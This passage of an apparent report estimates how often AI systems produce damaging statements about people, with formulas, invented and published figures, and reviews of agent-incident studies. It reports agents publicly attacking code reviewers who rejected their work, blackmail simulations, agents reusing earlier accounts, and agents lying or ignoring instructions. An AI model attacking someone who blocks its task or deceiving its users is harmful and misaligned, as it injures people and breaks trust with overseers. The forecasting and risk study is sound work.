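| Instructed attack | An operator can continue after a model refuses (the campaign against Sanae Takaichi); other people can keep a fake circulating (Eric Eiswert) | New attacks stop when the operator loses interest or money |
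| Instrumental targeting | The post about Scott Shambaugh stayed online after the agent apologised | An agent has less reason to continue once the obstacle has gone |

A model generates a confabulation anew each time it answers, so there is no original to take down. Purely invented details tend to change between answers, but an accusation based on a persistent confusion, such as the one between Keene and Hall, can be much more consistent.

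An instructed attack continues only while someone keeps paying, prompting or posting. If the operator stops, the existing posts remain, along with any copies strangers have made.

The inference about instrumental targeting is the weakest of the three. Anthropic's blackmail simulations suggest that an obstacle affects whether an attack starts, but they don't show that removing the obstacle stops it. The agent that attacked Shambaugh apologised even though its code was still rejected. A campaign could also outlast its original task if later agents reuse an earlier agent's accounts, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

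For a published attack, the tester first visits each page once to check whether the post and its copies are still online. The tester then uses the sampling protocol to check whether chatbots repeat the attack. The tester should record whether each answer presents the accusation as fact or attributes it to the operator or agent that wrote it, because an answer such as "an AI agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice after he rejected its code" reports the attack accurately.

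## How to forecast the volume of damaging statements

Asking a chatbot about one person repeatedly can show how often it accuses them. To forecast the total for everybody, a forecaster has to multiply quantities that are easier to estimate, such as the number of queries and the share of wrong answers.

### One formula for each source

For confabulation, the formula is:

damaging answers = Q × n × e × d

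A system answers Q queries a day, and a share n of them name a person. It gives false answers to a share e of those queries, and a share d of the false answers are damaging.

For instructed attacks:

published attacks = M × a × c × p

M is the number of operators with a motive to attack someone in a given month, and a is the number of attempts each makes. AI tools complete a share c of the attempts, and the operators publish a share p of the results.

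For instrumental targeting:

attacks = T × b × r

T is the number of tasks agents attempt in a day, b is the share of those tasks that an identifiable person blocks, and r is the share of blocked tasks in which the agent attacks that person.

Each share applies only to what remains after the previous step. If a study finds that one in 1,000 of all answers about people is damaging, that number already includes e, so multiplying by e again would make the forecast far too low.

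The three results shouldn't be added together because they are in different units. The first formula counts generated answers, most of which only one person reads. The second counts published attacks. The third counts attacks by agents, and a single attack can contain many damaging statements, as the post about Scott Shambaugh did.

### The formulas with invented numbers

Suppose a chatbot answers one billion queries a day and 0.5% of them name a private person. It gets 10% of those answers wrong, and one wrong answer in 1,000 is damaging. One answer in 10,000 is then both false and damaging:

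1,000,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 500 a day

For instructed attacks, suppose 10,000 people in a country want to smear somebody this month. Each makes 20 attempts, AI tools complete half of them, and the operators publish a tenth of what they get:

10,000 × 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10,000 a month

For instrumental targeting, suppose agents attempt one million tasks a day, a person blocks 5% of them, and the agent attacks that person in one blocked task out of 10,000:

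1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 5 a day

If the number of tasks doubles every four months and nothing else changes, it will double three times in a year, and attacks will rise eightfold to 40 a day.

Published figures can replace some of these inputs, though not the ones that matter most.

### Traffic and error rates for chatbots and search

In mid-2025, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, who sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) reports about 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that ChatGPT had passed one billion. OpenAI has not published a newer message count, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a guide for marketers.

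If each user still sends as many messages as in mid-2025, the total is now about 3.6 billion a day. It may be higher, because OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. The average across all users probably rises by less than 50%, since new people keep joining.

Many of these messages are not attempts to look something up. About a tenth involve tutoring, and more than half of work messages are requests for ChatGPT to perform a task, such as writing. Google searches are therefore a better starting point for forecasting statements about people.

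Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day. Chandler (2026) estimates in *Google AI Overviews* that Google's AI summaries produce 225 billion inaccurate answers a year, based on an error rate of 9%. Since 9% of five trillion is 450 billion, his estimate holds only if about half of all searches produce a summary, or about 6.8 billion summaries a day.

The 9% comes from a test that the startup Oumi ran for the *New York Times*. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi checked 4,326 searches in each of two rounds. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% of the time in February, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

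With that many searches, the second round's sampling error is less than one percentage point either way. The choice of questions is a much bigger problem. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI wrote for testing models. In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson said that the benchmark is old and full of errors, that Oumi used one AI to grade another, and that the questions don't reflect "what people are actually searching".

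Google's last objection is a good one, even though the company has an obvious interest in a lower number. A different set of questions can greatly change the result. Fortune (2025) reports that Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search products excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Together they got more than 60% wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Those products are now old, but the gap between their error rates and Google's 9% is probably due as much to the task as to the technology.

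Oumi also found that the linked sources failed to confirm 56% of Gemini 3's correct answers, up from 37% for Gemini 2, The Decoder reports. This makes false answers harder to spot, though it doesn't change how many there are. A reader who follows a link and finds nothing about a person's supposed conviction can't conclude that the claim is false, because the sources linked for many true answers don't confirm them either.

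The table puts Google's figures into the formula, keeping the invented values where no measurement exists.

| Input | Invented example | Google's AI summaries | Basis for the Google figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries a day (Q) | 1 billion | 6.8 billion | Reported searches, assuming half produce a summary |
| Share naming a private person (n) | 0.5% | 0.5% | Invented |
| Share answered falsely (e) | 10% | 9% | Oumi's test, which was not about private people |
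| Share of false answers that are damaging (d) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Invented |
| Damaging answers a day | 500 | About 3,100 | |

### The number that matters most

Two of the four inputs behind the total of 3,100 are guesses, so it is less precise than it looks. A forecaster can give each input a range to work out how much it contributes to the uncertainty. Suppose the traffic figure could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the share of queries naming a private person by a factor of 5, the error rate by a factor of 3, and the share of errors that are damaging by a factor of 30.

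If the inputs are independent, their uncertainties combine through the squares of their logarithms:

(log F)² = (log 1.5)² + (log 5)² + (log 3)² + (log 30)²

This gives an overall factor F of about 51, so the forecast runs from about 60 to 160,000 damaging answers a day.

| Input | Could be wrong by a factor of | Share of total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a day | 1.5 | 1% |
| Share naming a private person | 5 | 17% |
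| Share answered falsely | 3 | 8% |
| Share of false answers that are damaging | 30 | 74% |

The ranges are judgements, but the damaging share would add the most uncertainty under almost any reasonable choice of ranges, because the usual tests of accuracy don't measure it. Knowing Google's exact traffic would reduce the overall uncertainty factor only from 51 to 50. Knowing the damaging share to within a factor of 2 would reduce it to about 8, and the forecast would then range from roughly 400 to 25,000 damaging statements a day.

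The public debate is mostly about the other inputs to the forecast. Google and Oumi disagree about whether the error rate is 9%, but settling that would barely help forecast accusations.

### Measuring something that rarely happens

Asking about a random sample of people would directly measure the share of damaging answers, but the sample would have to be huge. If one answer in 10,000 is false and damaging, even 30,000 answers would contain only about three.

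*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each question will produce a harmful answer, instead of recording whether it did so once. This gives more information from a smaller sample. A question that has produced only harmless answers can still have a small probability of producing a harmful one.

They found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. If pₙ is the probability for the worst question in a set of n, then approximately:

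−log pₙ = A × n⁻ᵏ

A and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest questions in a small test.

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot about 1,000 people and measures p, the fraction of answers about each person that contain an accusation. For the worst-affected person in 100, p is 1 in 10,000. For the worst-affected person in 1,000, it is 1 in 1,000. The tenfold increase in the number of people has therefore reduced −log₁₀ p by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If each further tenfold increase also reduces it by a quarter, it would be 2.25 for the worst-affected person in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the worst-affected person in 100,000. The chatbot would then accuse the worst-affected person in 100,000 in about 2% of its answers about them.

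An average rate can hide a few people who fare terribly. A rate of one in 10,000 could mean that everyone faces the same small risk, or that the chatbot accuses one person in 10,000 every time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is much better than being wrong by a factor of 30, but still not very precise. The method also requires the test questions to resemble the real ones.

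A newer paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), uses similar mathematics to forecast risks on questions it has not tested. It takes 309 harmful requests, each in 25 wordings, and tests a random 30% of the 7,725 versions to forecast the rest. Most of the untested questions are therefore rewordings of tested ones. Forecasting accusations would be harder, because questions about people the tester has never asked about would not be rewordings of tested questions.

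### How many tasks agents attempt

Nobody publishes a count of all the tasks that AI agents attempt, so forecasters have to use indirect measures. The broadest comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), an AISI study that collected 177,436 publicly available tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A tool might let an agent search a database, edit a file or send an email.

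Monthly downloads of these tools rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. The share of downloads that went to tools for changing things, rather than reading or analysing them, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. This share matters for the forecast because an agent that can only read can't publish an attack. But most of the tools for changing things do tasks like editing files, so 65% is not the share of agents that could post about somebody.

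Downloads are also a rough measure of the number of tasks. One download could be used for thousands of tasks or none, and an agent that starts on a new virtual machine may download the same tool again. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 tool packages to download data, and warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, so the people most likely to block an agent's work are code reviewers. The number of pull requests agents open is a better measure than downloads of how often that could happen. LongPort's *AI Agents Arrive, GitHub Is "Swamped"*, citing The Information, reports that agents opened about 4 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2025 and over 17 million in March 2026.

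Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) gives more recent weekly figures for public projects. In the week dated October 26, six leading agents opened about 2.1 million pull requests that carried some sign of the agent's involvement, or roughly 300,000 a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, opened 1.6 million of them.

This works out at about 9 million a month, fewer than the 17 million reported for March. The difference doesn't show a fall, because Amplifying counts only public projects and misses any agent that leaves no mark. Forecasters should calculate growth using figures from a single source.

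| Measure | Period | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of agent tools | January 2025 to February 2026 | 175-fold | 1.7 months |
| Number of public agent tools | January 2025 to February 2026 | 36-fold | 2.5 months |
| Agents' pull requests on GitHub | September 2025 to March 2026 | About fourfold | 2.9 months |
| Marked public pull requests from six agents | Four weeks to October 26, 2026 | Almost none | None |

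The first three rows suggest that the invented doubling time of four months is too long, while the last suggests that it is far too short. The last row covers only four weeks, though, and Codex and Cursor were still growing while the others shrank. Amplifying's sample of recent public pull requests also suggests a pause. Agents had marked 21% of them in the November edition and 17.8% in December (Amplifying, 2026). Each sample contains fewer than 2,000 pull requests, so the difference could depend on when the firm took each sample.

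Even GitHub, which has all the data, has struggled to forecast this. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that the company began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, and four months later decided it needed to prepare for a thirtyfold increase.

### How many tasks a person blocks

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Projects accepted 71.5% of them. To find out why others were rejected, the researchers sampled 600 rejected pull requests and examined the 562 that were still available.

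| What happened | Number | Did a person block the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed with no meaningful human involvement | 228 | Usually not |
| Duplicated other work | 142 | A person often closed it, but without judging the code |
| Failed automated tests | 99 | Mainly the software did |
| Unwanted, wrong, incomplete or otherwise unsuitable | 93 | Yes |

Counting only the last row, a person blocked 93 of 562 rejected requests, or 17%. Since 28.5% of all requests failed, that is about 5% of the total:

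0.285 × 93 ÷ 562 ≈ 0.047

Including the duplicates and failed tests raises the share to about 17% of all requests, so the invented value of 5% is at the low end of a plausible range. The sample gives a rough answer at best, because the researchers chose it to cover all five agents rather than to match how much each one produces.

Two other studies show that the share of unexplained rejections depends on how researchers classify them. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear explanation from a reviewer in 67.9% of its rejected requests, whereas *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) could not determine the reason in 33.1%. An unexplained rejection still counts as a block if the agent can see who closed the request, which it nearly always can on GitHub.

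With 300,000 pull requests a day and 5% blocked, maintainers refuse about 15,000 a day. If agents attacked someone after one in 10,000 refusals, which is an invented rate, they would make about 1.5 attacks a day on public GitHub projects alone.

### Checking the forecast against known incidents

A forecast for a past period can be compared with what happened. If agents' pull requests grew steadily from 4 million in September 2025 to 17 million in March 2026, agents opened about 65 million over those seven months. If maintainers refused 5% of them, that was about 3.2 million refusals. One attack for every 10,000 refusals would have meant about 320 attacks.

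The public record for those months has one well-documented case on GitHub, the attack on Shambaugh, and the operator might have ordered it. If the invented rate is right, more than 99% of attacks must have gone unrecognised or unreported. Some certainly could have, but 320 hostile posts about maintainers would probably have produced more than one well-known case.

The real rate for ordinary coding agents is probably well below one in 10,000, because most of them work for a programmer who sees the rejection, and many can't publish anything outside the project. Dividing one known attack by 3.2 million refusals gives a low-end estimate, at which today's 15,000 refusals a day would lead to one attack about every seven months. That estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that nobody missed an attack.

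The two attack rates differ by a factor of about 320, while the estimates of how many tasks people block differ by a factor of 3 or 4. Most of the uncertainty in this forecast therefore comes from the attack rate, just as most of the uncertainty in the confabulation forecast comes from the damaging share. Simulations can't establish the attack rate, because researchers chose scenarios in which agents were likely to misbehave.

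*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) gives some evidence about the trend from a wider search for misbehaving agents. The researchers collected 3.4 million X posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception, surprise or alarm and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. One AI model discarded the obviously irrelevant posts, and another scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for evidence that an AI system had acted covertly or against its user's wishes. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 that scored at least 5. The attack on Shambaugh was the only one to score 8, and none scored 9.

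The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that more discussion does not fully explain the increase. But agents were also doing far more work. At the growth rate reported for GitHub, their pull requests would have risen about 2.6-fold over the same four months. More use and more posting could together explain most of the increase, even if agents were no more likely to misbehave on a given task.

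The last month also began the day before the attack on Shambaugh, and that attack could have prompted people to look for similar behaviour and share it. In any case, these incidents mostly involve things like ignoring instructions and lying to users, so their growth is only indirect evidence about damaging statements.

### Why incident counts are not rates

Entries in an incident database can cover very different numbers of cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that has a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for the study of nearly 700 cases. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists all 19 unauthorised actions in AISI's July exercise as Incident 1633. The blocks on six people's names in ChatGPT also share one entry.

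The AI Incident Database groups a new case with an earlier one as a "variant" if both involve the same causes, harms and AI system. This suits a catalogue of ways AI can fail, but it means a chatbot could accuse a thousand people in the same way without adding a thousand incidents. The number of entries will therefore tend to grow more slowly than the number of victims.

News coverage creates a second bias. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that databases built from news reports favour incidents that are novel, emotional or clearly harmful. The first agent to attack a maintainer made news around the world, but the fiftieth may not, so the count could fall just because journalists have lost interest.

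Some catalogues are not meant to be representative. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR chose 18 of them as the most interesting from its own tests, which produced more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 come from reports that Anthropic published about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it discloses, so using the list to rank companies would penalise the most open one.

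Lawsuits are an even worse measure. At 3,100 damaging answers a day, Google's summaries would produce more than a million a year, yet Eugene Volokh has counted nine American lawsuits. That number could double to 18 because one successful case encouraged lawyers to take on more clients, even if the volume of damaging statements stayed the same.

Forecasters can use incident databases to learn which kinds of harm have happened and to spot new ones. To estimate a rate from a database, they also need the number of opportunities for the harm and the share of cases that people report. The number of opportunities is sometimes available, as with pull requests, but the share reported almost never is.

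### How the totals change over time

The volume of damaging confabulations changes smoothly because they come from a huge number of separate answers. If the answers are independent and an average of 500 a day are damaging, most days will have between about 455 and 545. The average rises with use and falls as accuracy improves.

A forecaster could easily get the direction of change wrong, because growth in use and a falling error rate can have opposite effects of similar size. According to published figures, ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about 43% between mid-2025 and August 2026, and the error rate in Oumi's test of Google fell by 40%, from 15% to 9%. If both changes applied to the same product, the number of false answers would fall by 14%. If each user also sent 50% more messages, the number would rise by 29%.

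**Instructed attacks** come in bursts because events such as elections and strikes give many people a reason to attack the same few targets at once. Suppose an ordinary month has 10,000 published attacks, but in the two months before an election, twice as many operators make three times as many attempts each. Each of those months then has 60,000 attacks. The average for the year is about 18,000 a month, which is nearly double the ordinary figure but less than a third of the peak.

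A new feature can have the same effect as an election. Nobody could have used the previous month's figures to predict the 14-fold jump in Grok's images. Grok posted the images itself, so the published share p was close to 100%. The completed share c fell when X restricted the tool.

The total volume also depends heavily on the largest operators. If 9,999 people make two attempts each and one government office makes 100,000, that office accounts for 83% of all attempts, and a survey of ordinary users would miss it.

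**Instrumental targeting** starts from almost nothing and depends on how fast two things change, the number of tasks and the attack rate. If tasks double every D months and the attack rate halves every H months, the number of attacks after t months is:

attacks now × 2^(t/D − t/H)

Attacks therefore increase only if tasks double faster than the attack rate halves. The table starts from the invented figure of five a day.

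| Tasks double every | Attack rate halves every | Attacks a day after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Never | 40 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 10 |
| 4 months | 3 months | 2.5 |
| Never | 6 months | 1.25 |

The attack rate probably won't fall this smoothly. It can drop suddenly when a company releases a better-behaved model, as it did in AISI's simulations between Claude Mythos 5 and its successor, and it can rise just as suddenly. People also keep running old models, so the average across all agents will lag behind the newest test results.

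### When errors are not independent

The calculations above treat each answer or task as a separate event, but a model tends to repeat its errors. If a chatbot makes each false claim to 50 people on average, 500 damaging answers a day contain only ten different claims and perhaps ten victims. The daily total would also vary much more, typically by about 160 either way instead of 22. To estimate how many people are harmed, a forecaster has to count distinct claims and names.

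A new model can suddenly change the volume of damaging statements. Stein warns that a fault in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it. Claude Code accounted for about three-quarters of the pull requests from the six agents that Amplifying tracked, so a bad update from Anthropic could multiply attacks on maintainers across many projects at once, and a good one could eliminate most of them. A forecast's range should include both outcomes.

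One operator can also run thousands of agents with the same instructions. Suppose somebody launches 5,000 agents with a personality file that tells them never to back down. If a person blocks each agent once a day and the agents attack in 1% of those cases, they will make 50 attacks a day, ten times the invented forecast for everyone else. Forecasters could not predict this from the number of agents or tasks, because all the attacks come from one person's decision.

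Forecasters can group incidents by operator and by model before estimating a rate. Fifty attacks from one operator are good evidence about that operator's instructions, but they are little more useful than a single attack for predicting how other people's agents behave.

### What a forecast can tell an individual

Forecasters can estimate how many damaging statements confabulation will produce, but they can't name most of the victims in advance. Suppose AI systems gave 500 damaging answers a day, each about a different person, in a country of 250 million adults. The average adult would have about a one in 1,400 chance of being the subject of one in a year. That average is nearly useless for estimating any particular person's risk, because the number of people who look someone up ranges from none to thousands.

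A person can better estimate the number of damaging statements about them from the number of queries about them. That estimate could still be far too low if they share a name with a convicted fraudster, and they would only find this out by testing the name.

With instrumental targeting, the likely targets are easier to predict than the number of damaging statements. The total is uncertain by a factor of hundreds, but a project can list the people who can refuse an agent's work before the agent submits anything. A maintainer who handles most of the refusals can know she is the most likely target but have no idea whether to expect an attack this year or this decade.

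National figures on instructed attacks don't show how many attacks a given person faces or who the targets are. Someone who knows the people involved could make a reasonable guess at the target and the timing, though probably not at the number of posts. For example, a campaign manager knows who the opponents are and when the election is, and a head teacher knows which dismissed employee has been making threats.
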